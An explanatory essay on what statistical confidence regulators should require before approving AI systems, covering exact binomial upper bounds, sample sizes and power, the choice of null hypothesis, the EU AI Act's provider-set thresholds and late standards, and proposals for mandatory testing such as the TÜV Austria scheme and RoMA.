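# What statistical confidence regulators should demand before approving AI deployment

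## How an approval test works

Regulators often decide whether to approve a product based on a limited number of tests. Blood banks count white cells in a sample of filtered blood units, sewage works expose fish and water fleas to a sample of their discharge, and AI developers run their systems on a set of test cases. By chance, a product that fails too often may do well in the tests and be approved (a false approval), or a good product may do badly and be refused (a false refusal). A statistical test can limit how often these mistakes happen. The confidence a regulator demands sets the limit for false approvals. With 95% confidence, a product that fails too often is approved no more than 5% of the time.

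AI regulations mostly lack such numbers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed the rules of the EU, China and the United States and found that none contains a measurable definition of acceptable risk or a technical method for checking that a system meets one.

### Conformity assessment and approval by an authority

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on conformity assessment, a procedure that EU law also uses for products such as machinery. The Act defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and places it on the market under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. For high-risk systems outside products that other EU laws already cover, the provider generally does the assessment itself and then issues an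 EU declaration of conformity, according to the Portuguese government page *Certification and Conformity Assessment*. In other cases, a testing organisation designated by an EU country, called a notified body, also takes part.

Harmonised standards, written by European standards organisations, can make the provider's task easier. A product that follows them has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the corresponding law. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* page for manufacturers stresses that these standards are voluntary. A manufacturer who uses another technical solution must explain in more detail how the product complies.

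When an authority grants approval, the applicant supplies the evidence and an official decides whether to approve. In the United States, for example, a blood establishment that filters the white cells out of blood components needs a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them across state lines. If it later makes a major change to its process, it needs further approval before distributing anything made the new way. Conformity assessment requires no official decision before the sale, though market surveillance authorities can intervene afterwards.

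The arithmetic of a test is the same whether an authority approves the system or the provider assesses it, but who chooses the numbers that go into it differs. An approving authority can publish those numbers or reject an application that lacks them. A provider that assesses its own system sets the pass mark itself, unless the law or a standard has already set it.

### Building the test

A system that sorts emergency calls by urgency, for example, fails whenever it puts a call in the wrong class. Its true failure rate is the share of calls it would misclassify among all those it could receive in the use the developer describes. Nobody can observe that rate, so a test can only rule out some values of it.

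The regulator first sets a failure threshold, say 5%, that the system's true failure rate must stay below. Before any data arrive, the regulator cautiously presumes that the true rate is 5% or more. Statisticians call such a presumption the null hypothesis. The regulator keeps it unless the test results are strong enough evidence against it.

Someone then has to draw the cases randomly and independently from the application domain, which is the described range of people, inputs and conditions the developer intends the system for. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a description precise enough that engineers outside the development would understand it in the same way and could, at least in theory, gather cases from the domain one at a time. They compare an AI system to a kitchen knife, which may have a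 different chance of failing in a private European household than in a commercial kitchen. They also insist that no information about the test cases may reach the developers beforehand. A fixed public test set is therefore poor evidence for certification, because some of it eventually gets into training.

The system must also stay unchanged. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) ties a test result to one frozen configuration, meaning the model version together with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. Changing any of these makes it a different system, which needs its own count.

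Now the tester runs the cases. Suppose there are 59 and the system gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were exactly 5%, it would get any one call right with probability 0.95 and all 59 right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is 4.8%. A worse system would manage a clean run even less often. So a regulator who approves only after 59 clean cases lets a system at or above the threshold through at most 4.8% of the time. With 58 cases the figure would be 5.1%, slightly too much for a regulator who tolerates 5%. That tolerated maximum is the significance level, or alpha. (It is not the chance that an approved system is unsafe, which also depends on how many unsafe systems apply.)

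Demanding a clean run is harsh, and a regulator can allow some failures in a larger sample. For that the tester needs the chance that a system with true failure rate p produces k or fewer failures in n independent cases:

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. This chance falls as p rises. At some value of p it has dropped to exactly alpha, and that value is the exact upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes it as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. Any higher rate would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The regulator approves only if the bound lies below the threshold. For no failures in 59 cases the bound is 4.95%, and the system passes.

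Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the measured failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. With no failures, the measured rate and its standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is zero whether the test had 59 cases or one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by trial and error, rejects this approximation for safety work because it is unreliable near zero. The exact bound holds with at least the stated confidence for every sample size and every true failure rate, provided that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution.

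Engineers know these sample sizes from other work. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) examines how many runs of a nuclear safety simulation are needed to obtain, with 95% confidence, a value above 95% of all possible outcomes. The largest result of 59 runs is enough, because it falls short only if all 59 runs land in the lower 95%. The second largest of 93, the third largest of 124, the fourth largest of 153 and the fifth largest of 181 also meet the requirement. As an approval test, the last plan allows 4 failures in 181 cases. The binomial formula gives the chance that a system of a given quality passes.

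| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 63% | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 70% | 96% |

The FDA already takes this approach. Its 2012 guidance for blood establishments, *Pre-Storage Leukocyte Reduction of Whole Blood and Blood Components Intended for Transfusion*, recommends a plan that gives 95% confidence that more than 95% of filtered units meet the standard. An establishment can show this by testing 60 units with no failures, 94 with at most one, or 124 with at most two.

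The guidance also allows an establishment with one failure in the first 60 units to test 71 more and pass if none of those fails. A process with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing on the first 60 units and a further 0.4% chance of passing after the second test, for a total of just under 5%.

The FDA forbids choosing the plan after seeing the results. An establishment that set out to test 94 units may not stop at 60 just because none of the first 60 failed. The reason is that if it could stop at 60 with no failures, or otherwise continue to 94 and pass with the one failure the larger plan allows, a process at the threshold would pass about 7% of the time.

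The count also depends on what the rules treat as a failure. Blood from donors with sickle cell trait can block a filter, and the FDA lets establishments exclude and replace these units because the process was not at fault. An AI developer with similar freedom to exclude failures would face an easier test than one would expect from the sample size, so the rules have to define failure before the first case is run.

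### Threshold, alpha and power

The FDA's plan uses the figure 95% twice, with different meanings. "More than 95% of the units" sets the threshold, which is the failure rate society will accept from the product, at 5%. "95% confidence" sets alpha, which is the risk the regulator will accept of approving a product that fails too often, also at 5%. Someone who asks for "95% safety" hasn't specified either the threshold or alpha.

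Power is the chance that a system with a stated, acceptable failure rate passes. Applicants care about it, and regulators easily forget it. The 59-case test is short but hard to pass, even for a good system. A system that fails only 1% of the time, one-fifth of the threshold rate, passes it 55% of the time. With 181 cases and 4 failures allowed, the same system passes 96% of the time at the same threshold and alpha. The extra 122 cases make a good system more likely to pass without helping a bad one, so the good system's developer has reason to pay for them.

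At a threshold of 5%, tightening alpha from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 59 clean cases to 90, and cuts the chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes from 55% to about 40%. Lowering the threshold increases the sample far more. With alpha at 5%, a zero-failure test needs 299 cases for a threshold of 1% and 2,995 for a threshold of 0.1%. The number is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so a threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many cases. These larger samples don't increase power, since a system that fails at a fifth of the threshold still passes a zero-failure test only about 55% of the time, whether the threshold is 5%, 1% or 0.1%. Raising that to 96% at a threshold of 1% requires 913 cases with 4 failures allowed.

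deVadoss works through a plan with a 5% threshold, an alpha of 2.5% and 400 cases, of which at most 11 may fail. A system with a true failure rate of 2.1% passes this test 85% of the time, one at 3.3% passes 33% of the time, and one at 4.6% passes 4% of the time. All three are acceptable by the regulator's own threshold. A developer who aims just under the limit will nearly always fail the test, so the threshold in the rulebook is looser than the quality that a developer must reach in practice.

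*Available Guardrails* points out that anyone can predict the chance of passing before the test begins by putting an expected true error rate into the binomial formula. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes a similar approach to planning tests for AI systems. The tester assumes a true failure rate of about half the threshold, sets limits on both kinds of error, and derives from these a clear rule for when testing can end. If the required sample is too expensive, the regulator and the applicant learn this early and can argue openly about which of the three numbers to relax.

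### A measured rate below the threshold

Suppose the emergency-call system makes 2 errors in 59 cases. The measured failure rate is 3.4%, so a developer might well report that the system beats the 5% threshold. But with an alpha of 5%, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 10.3%, so the regulator cannot rule out that the system fails at twice the permitted rate.

Approving on the measured rate alone amounts to a test with a very large alpha. If the rule were "fewer than 5% of the 59 cases fail", a system whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass 43% of the time, and one whose true rate is 8% would pass 14% of the time. Under the upper-bound rule, they would pass 4.8% and 0.7% of the time. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) contains a short proof that the upper bound is never below the measured rate at any alpha up to 50%, because a system whose true failure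 rate equals the measured rate produces a result that low or lower at least half the time. A measured rate exactly at the threshold is little evidence of which side of the limit the system is on, since a system exactly at the threshold would ordinarily produce that result.

To pass, a system's measured failure rate must be below the threshold by a margin that depends on the sample size. With 59 cases, the highest measured rate that passes is zero. With 181 cases, it is 2.2%, or four failures. A fifth failure would raise the measured rate to only 2.8%, but it would raise the upper bound to 5.7%, and the system would fail. With 400 cases, deVadoss's plan accepts 2.75%, even with its stricter alpha. A failure rate reported without the number of cases, as in many published benchmark scores, is not enough to determine whether the system would pass.

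### Turning the null hypothesis round

The test so far presumes that the system is unacceptable unless the data show convincingly that it is acceptable. A regulator could instead presume that the system is acceptable and refuse it only when the data show convincingly that it fails too often. The formula is the same and alpha can stay at 5%, but alpha now limits false refusals, and nothing limits false approvals.

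With 59 cases and a 5% threshold, the second regulator refuses a system only if 7 or more cases fail, so it approves one with 6 failures, a measured failure rate of 10%. A system that truly fails 10% of the time passes this test 62% of the time, but would pass the first regulator's test only 0.2% of the time. The difference is larger with smaller samples. With 10 cases, the first regulator can't approve any system, because even zero failures leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The second regulator refuses only if 3 or more cases fail, so a system that fails 20% of the time passes 68% of the time. With no cases at all, the second regulator approves every system, so developers do best under its rule by testing as little as the law permits.

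American water regulators ran into this problem. Laboratories test the discharge of sewage works by comparing small organisms kept in it with others kept in clean control water. Under the traditional method of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the null hypothesis was that the discharge is not toxic. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) explains that when a test was imprecise, even large differences between the two groups could not reach statistical significance, and toxic discharge passed. The document introduced an alternative test with the null hypothesis that the discharge is toxic. Careful laboratory work now helps permit holders whose discharge is clean, and an EPA training course (2024) lists this incentive to produce good data among the method's main advantages.

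EPA set its three numbers separately. For long-term effects, discharge counts as toxic if it reduces the organisms' response, such as growth or reproduction, by 25% or more. Discharge at that limit may pass at most 25% of the time, and for some species only 5%. Discharge that reduces the response by 10% should fail at most 5% of the time. Under the traditional method, EPA had limited how often clean discharge fails, to 5%, but had never set a rate for toxic discharge that passes. The new numbers aren't especially strict, since for several species they allow a higher rate of false approvals than false refusals, but anyone can now see this and object.

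*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper on municipal treatment plants, objects to the presumption itself, arguing that treating discharge as toxic until proven otherwise raises the risk of false permit violations. The complaint is fair for small or noisy samples. But uncertainty has to count against someone, and the choice of null hypothesis determines whom, much as the burden of proof does in court. The permit holder can reduce its risk by paying for more replicates, a remedy that people downstream of a badly run test don't have.

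Reversing the null hypothesis also changes what the standard error terms mean. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is the failure to reject a false one. If the null hypothesis is that the system fails too often, a type I error is a false approval. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses the null hypothesis that the system is good, so its type I error is a false refusal. An "alpha of 5%" in a developer's report can therefore mean strong protection for the public or none, depending on a null hypothesis that may not appear in the report. The meanings of "false approval" and "false refusal" don't depend on the null hypothesis.

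The formula works with any threshold, any alpha and either null hypothesis, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the application domain as an openly political judgment, with statistics used only to check that the upper bound does not exceed that probability. Under the AI Act, the provider now makes much of that choice. Even if everyone accepts the numbers, the test covers only failures that someone can define and count, in cases like those the tester sampled. This leaves open who should choose the threshold, the error rates and the null hypothesis, and whether a test of this kind is enough to decide approval.

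## The European approach of letting providers set the threshold

The AI Act mostly leaves the choice of threshold, error rates and null hypothesis to the provider. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before selling them, set the threshold in advance and keep the results on file. The Act doesn't give a number for the threshold, and the technical standards that might provide one are late.

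Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, among them biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The emergency-call system from the previous section belongs on this list too. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under another EU law, as many medical devices do. (General-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice.)

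### What the Act requires of a test

The rules on test evidence are in four parts of the European Commission's official online text: *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 15* on accuracy and robustness, *Annex IV* on documentation, and *Article 43* on who does the assessment.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The metric is what the tester measures, such as the share of calls in the wrong class, and the threshold is the value the system has to meet. The Act gets no closer to statistics than the word "probabilistic", which leaves providers a wide choice of rules. One provider could require fewer than 5% of the test calls to end up in the wrong class. Another could require the upper confidence bound on the true failure rate to lie below 5%,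 at an alpha of 5%. Both rules are arguably probabilistic thresholds, but the system with 2 errors in 59 calls would pass the first and fail the second.

The word "prior" constrains providers more, because it stops them from running the test and then choosing a threshold that the result meets. A provider can still try the system out informally, measure a failure rate of 4%, write down 5% and run the official test a week later. That threshold is set before the test, but it reflects what the product can do rather than what callers can tolerate. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not say who decides, so a provider that assesses its own system makes that judgment itself.

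Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, where robustness means that the system keeps performing when conditions change, for instance on a noisy phone line. The provider must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but it has no duty to set them itself. Recital 74, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing systems misclassify 2% of emergency calls, a provider whose system misclassifies 5% will need to justify the higher rate, even though no law sets a 2% limit.

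Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. The provider must explain why its metrics are appropriate, but Annex IV does not separately require it to justify the threshold or to state a confidence level or a minimum number of cases. An official who has the logs can still count the cases and failures and quickly calculate the upper bound on the failure rate. For many systems, the file will therefore contain the data needed for a proper statistical test, but officials will have no rule for what to conclude from it.

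The same annex requires accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which makes the lack of a sample-size requirement more serious. If the emergency-call system serves callers in six languages, and each language must meet the 5% threshold at an alpha of 5%, the provider needs at least 59 error-free cases per language, or 354 in all. Under Annex IV as it stands, a provider could base the accuracy figure for each language on a dozen calls.

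Under Article 43, providers check their own compliance for every Annex III use except biometrics, through a procedure called internal control that involves no notified body. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Otherwise, a notified body must take part. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product. A notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and since the Act gives it no threshold either, it has to judge the one the provider chose. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without new legislation from Parliament and Council.

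### The missing accuracy standard

Harmonised standards could make "appropriate" more precise. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them in a joint committee. According to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the standard on quality management (EN 18286:2026) had been published by July 2026. A quality management standard governs how a company organises its work, and a company can organise its testing well but still use a poor threshold. The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285) were still in development.

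Work on accuracy has moved from part 2 of the planned standard to a new part 4. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), told companies in a non-binding guide that prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", would be the basis for evaluating both once it became a harmonised standard. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed part 2 under the title "Transparency". The German standards institute, DIN, still uses the old title on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page for part 2, but the abstract below it is about transparency. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for part 4, two days after the rules for the uses in Annex III were originally due to apply.

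According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, part 4 will offer terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and will not be specific to any sector. A document with that scope could specify how providers should state a threshold and test against it, but could hardly set one number for both exam marking and border control. Part 4's title and scope do not mention robustness, and neither do the titles of the major European projects on the July list, so it is unclear which European standard will cover robustness.

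Even a finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and only for the requirements it covers. EN 18286 doesn't cover accuracy, and no accuracy standard exists yet. If none has been cited when the rules start to apply, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications. Providers of hiring software will assess themselves with or without a standard, but without one they will have to describe in their documentation what they did instead.

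The delay in the standards has also delayed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the change to the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 9, Article 15 or Annex IV, so the delay does not affect what counts as enough evidence.

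A system already on the market when the testing rules begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without ever running the test that Article 9 describes. Systems intended for public authorities, as many emergency-call systems would be, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

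The regulation also lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, document their systems on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies must accept this form. If it had boxes for the threshold, the number of cases, the number of failures and the upper bound, these companies would report a statistical test without any change to the Act.

### A pass mark without a confidence level

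In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The standard would not by itself give a presumption of conformity, but the European committee's remit includes adopting international standards where they fit.

Under the draft, the developer first describes the domain of use and the disturbances the system is likely to meet, then sets thresholds and justifies them in writing, and only then tests the system. For a system that reads text, one such test swaps neighbouring letters at random, to imitate typing errors, and counts how often the output changes. The test data must represent the domain, and the developer must evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. A developer who sets no threshold at the outset must define one during development, "considering a baseline performance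 evaluation", so the draft officially permits the informal trial described above.

Under the decision rule, a system "shall be considered robust" if its measured failure rate is lower than the threshold. No clause requires a confidence level or a minimum number of cases, so the protection depends entirely on how many cases the developer runs. A developer who tests ten cases against a 5% threshold complies with the rule, yet a system that truly fails 10% of the time would pass that test in 35% of attempts.

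The draft uses statistical inference only in examples. One describes a simulation that searches for rare failures and applies a hypothesis test, counting a network as robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. Under the accompanying rule, the developer sets that level in advance, but the rule doesn't specify a significance level (alpha). Another example mentions bootstrap confidence intervals, for which the developer samples new data sets from the original with replacement and retrains the model on each. The spread of the results shows roughly how much the outcome of training depends on the data, but the interval doesn't bound how often the one trained model a customer buys will fail.

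For classification metrics, ISO/IEC refers developers to an older specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213 of 2022. It does list significance tests, but the familiar ones compare systems with each other. The paired t-test compares average scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares ranked differences, and McNemar's test uses the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a new version of the emergency-call system corrects 30 of the old version's errors on 500 calls and makes 10 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so McNemar's test supports the claim that the new version is better. But the new version may still misclassify 50 of the 500 calls, which is twice the 5% threshold, so the test result helps a developer choose between versions but is almost irrelevant to approval.

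AESIA's accuracy guide includes a section on statistical significance among its measures for ensuring accuracy, so European authorities are aware of the idea. But the guide is not binding, and it leaves the provider to choose the metrics and their values according to the intended purpose.

### Why the law leaves the number open

Legislators would have had great trouble choosing a single failure threshold for the AI Act. In an emergency-call system, a single error rate counts an ambulance sent unnecessarily for a sprained ankle the same as a delayed response to a heart attack, which may kill someone. A face-recognition system can match two strangers or fail to recognise the right person, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Credit-scoring errors often cannot be counted, because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A threshold strict enough for the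 most dangerous of these uses could keep useful products for the others off the market.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Parliament and Council had to pass a regulation just to change the Act's dates, and they would have to do the same to update a threshold in the Act itself every time the technology improved. In the meantime, providers would have no legal reason to do better than the outdated figure. An "appropriate" standard, read together with the state of the art, becomes stricter as competitors improve, without any amendment. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats the law this way, as a system of controls proportionate to risk, and says further guidance and delegated acts are needed for these controls to keep up with technological change.

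The provider also has information that a general regulator doesn't, including the design, the training data, the complaints from earlier versions and some idea of who the customers are. The Act still limits the provider's discretion. An authority can later find that a declared threshold was not appropriate, and fines for breaching the high-risk obligations go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

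These are good reasons to let the threshold vary by use, and I don't expect any single figure to suit everything listed in Annex III.

The reasons for letting providers set the threshold are much weaker as reasons for omitting the confidence level, because the exact bound works the same way for exam marking and border control. A law could leave the threshold to the provider and still require every provider to report the number of cases, the number of failures and the upper bound at a stated alpha. Nessler and colleagues go further and want a statistically valid test to be mandatory.

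Providers may also not know their own risks well. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined a chatbot that gave regulated financial advice and fell under the high-risk rules. The chatbot answered 12,000 queries a day, and staff reviewed 50 of the responses. Its operators had not tested it for bias or with hostile inputs. They rebuilt its document collection every week without reassessing it, and over six weeks the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, while the official fact sheet remained unchanged. This is one company, and others may be far more diligent. But even with documentation and a quarterly audit, it would have had little knowledge of the risks on which to base a threshold.

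### A formula for "appropriate"

Paul and Nandy propose a way to keep the provider's freedom and make its choices visible. Their software runs 43 automatic checks before and after a release and stores the results by article of the Act. For robustness, it calculates the pass mark from three numbers:

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the share of robustness tests that the system passes, according to the provider's technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from the baseline that the provider declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The software checks that the measured pass rate reaches the pass mark and that the pass mark is not below the floor. It records all three numbers with their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

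Suppose a provider claims a baseline of 97%, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a floor of 90%. The pass mark is 95%, so the failure threshold is 5%. If the provider of an identical system claims only 92%, the pass mark is 90%, and the system may fail twice as often. The formula therefore gives providers an incentive to claim a lower baseline or set a wider tolerance. Market pressure partly offsets this incentive, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, so customers can see when a provider promises little.

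Protecting the public depends mostly on the floor, and until a harmonised standard exists, the provider chooses the floor too. The paper suggests HELM, a broad public evaluation of language models, as a possible source, but also notes that HELM results vary greatly between types of task, so a provider that wanted a low floor would have many results to choose from. Checking that the pass mark is not below the floor doesn't help, because the formula already sets the pass mark to the larger of the floor and another number. The check can only catch a provider that entered a pass mark without using the formula.

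The objection that providers choose their own pass mark therefore stands, although the formula weakens it. An authority that receives declared numbers from twenty providers of hiring software can see which of them has an unusually low floor or a generous tolerance, and ask why. The word "appropriate" alone doesn't allow that comparison. Paul and Nandy claim only that others can audit the choice, which remains subjective. For most Annex III uses, however, the Act doesn't require outside review before the sale.

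There is a separate problem that has nothing to do with who chooses. The software compares the pass mark with the measured pass rate, as the ISO/IEC draft does, and the formula has no confidence level. The adversarial suite for the chatbot had 200 attacks. With a pass mark of 95%, a system could fail 10 of 200 tests and pass, whereas a regulator using the upper bound at an alpha of 5% would allow 4. (Attacks that someone has collected to break a system are not random draws from the application domain, so for them even the stricter count shows only how the system copes with that collection.)

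This would be easy to fix by comparing the pass mark with a lower confidence bound on the robustness pass rate. The software already calculates how many responses staff must review to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence.

For bias, the software does run a significance test, but the null hypothesis, that answers don't differ between groups, favours the provider. The software sends the chatbot the same request many times, varying only details such as the customer's apparent age or income, and measures eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are and how many figures they contain. The system passes if none of the eight differs significantly between groups. With 500 queries, the test found differences in three features. A provider that sent only 20 would have had a much better chance of finding none, and the correction for running eight tests at once makes each difference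 even harder to detect. American water regulators had the same problem when discharge passed because the test was imprecise. Their solution would work here too, but the provider would first have to declare how large a difference between groups it considers tolerable.

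## The case for a mandatory test with a fixed error rate

Some AI researchers and certifiers don't want to leave the choice of test to providers. They argue that a valid statistical test should be the core of every conformity assessment, so that no system is certified on paperwork alone. Nessler and colleagues, two machine-learning researchers and a product manager at the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, made this argument in 2023 when they criticized a draft of the AI Act. They wrote that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality.

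Nessler and colleagues base their argument on how developers make these systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and can sometimes prove that they are correct. Training instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system does well on examples, and slightly different starting values can produce a very different system. Nobody can calculate beforehand what the trained system will do with a new input, and one that handles three or four inputs correctly may fail on a similar one. Developers can only find out how often it fails by measuring, as drug companies do in randomised trials. Nessler and colleagues also want human oversight, logging and protection against attacks, but they rank these below the measurement.

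### Domain, minimum performance and a fresh sample

For Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), a valid test needs a defined application domain, minimum performance requirements and an independent random sample. Their paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describes how TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners now audit for each of these.

The definition of the domain has to include a sampling plan, because the same system can get very different scores under different plans. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80% on a simple random sample but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, and a buyer whose machine makes mostly red parts needs to know which one is on the certificate.

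A risk analysis has to set the minimum performance. In conventional engineering, the analyst takes as given how likely a component is to fail. For a trained system, Nessler and colleagues instead have the analyst decide how often each kind of error may happen, and the system must then meet that limit. For emergency calls, the analysis might allow 10% of minor injuries to get an unnecessary ambulance but only 1% of heart attacks to be classed as low priority.

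Schweighofer and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the system is not good enough, usually with an alpha of 5%. If the requirement is more than 90% accuracy, a system that gets 94 of 100 cases right fails, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right has the same observed accuracy but passes, because that probability falls to 3.2%. Even 200 cases are few, since a system whose true accuracy is 94% would pass only about 58% of the time.

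When a system has several requirements to meet, Schweighofer and colleagues divide alpha by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one wrong conclusion. An approval decision doesn't need this correction if the system must pass every test. A system that misses a requirement can then be approved only if it passes the test for that requirement, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. For the emergency-call system with six languages, the correction would raise the minimum from 59 error-free calls per language to 94, or from 354 to 564 in total.

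### Fixed test sets and rules about training data

To find out whether an AI product works in the world, a certifier needs to test it on cases drawn from that world after training has ended. Reusing one good test set for every applicant could save a regulator money, but the set would leak into training. Nessler and colleagues think the idea also misunderstands benchmarks, which researchers keep fixed because they are comparing methods of building systems and need everyone to work on the same data.

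Leaks also happen by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and test data. X-rays of the same patient ended up in both, so the system could recognise patients it had already seen. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance dropped. In its own audits, Schweighofer's Austrian team has found frames from one video in both the training and the test data, and test sets too small to support any confident conclusion.

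The AI Act also requires training data to be sufficiently representative. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that this makes a system fair or accurate, because training does not give every example the same influence on the result. If 10% of callers speak Turkish and so do 10% of the training calls, the system may still do badly on Turkish calls. The developer might fix this by raising the Turkish share of the training calls to 30%, even though the data would then be less representative. Nessler and colleagues would let developers choose their training data freely and have the finished system tested for each property that matters, including fairness.

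This argument works well against using training-data rules as proof of performance. But such rules can still be useful, because a developer who never collected any Turkish calls will probably fail the test, and it is cheaper to find that out early.

### A threshold set by a public authority

Under the Austrian scheme, developers still do most of the risk analysis that produces the threshold. Schweighofer and colleagues would tighten the significance level for critical requirements according to how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. But with an emergency-call system, callers bear most of that risk.

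Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose that a public authority decide instead. In the first stage, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as rewordings or sensor noise, under which the system must keep working. They compare this to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die at the permitted speed. In the second stage, the developer checks the upper bound against the acceptable failure probability, and a system that passes gets a certificate. A material update or a change of domain requires a new certificate.

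Alpha is missing from the list of what the authority must fix. Levy and Perl use 99% confidence in one example and otherwise refer to "a given confidence level", without saying who sets it. The authority would have to fix alpha too, because a developer who could choose it could make the same data pass or fail.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing tools. The first, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), comes from Levy and Katz (2021). It needs only the system's answers and the confidence the system assigns to each possible label, so it works without access to the system's internals.

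RoMA starts from one input, such as a photo of a truck, and makes hundreds or thousands of copies with small random changes within a set limit. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong label. If that confidence exceeds a cut-off, say 60%, the system has made a confident mistake.

Levy and Katz consider these mistakes too rare to count directly, so they fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores and calculate how much of the curve lies above the cut-off. In their worked example, 10,000 copies of one image had an average score of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of copies should lead to a confident mistake, which gives the image a robustness score of about 96%.

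The calculation is valid only if the scores follow a bell curve, which RoMA checks with the Anderson–Darling test. If the scores fail, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which rescales them with a power function to bring them closer to a bell curve, and checks again. If they still fail, it returns no result. Levy and Katz tried the method on 10,000 small photos in ten categories. Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of the photos had scores that followed a bell curve. With it, RoMA gave a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. In the second experiment, the estimated chance of a confident mistake was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set different thresholds for different categories, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

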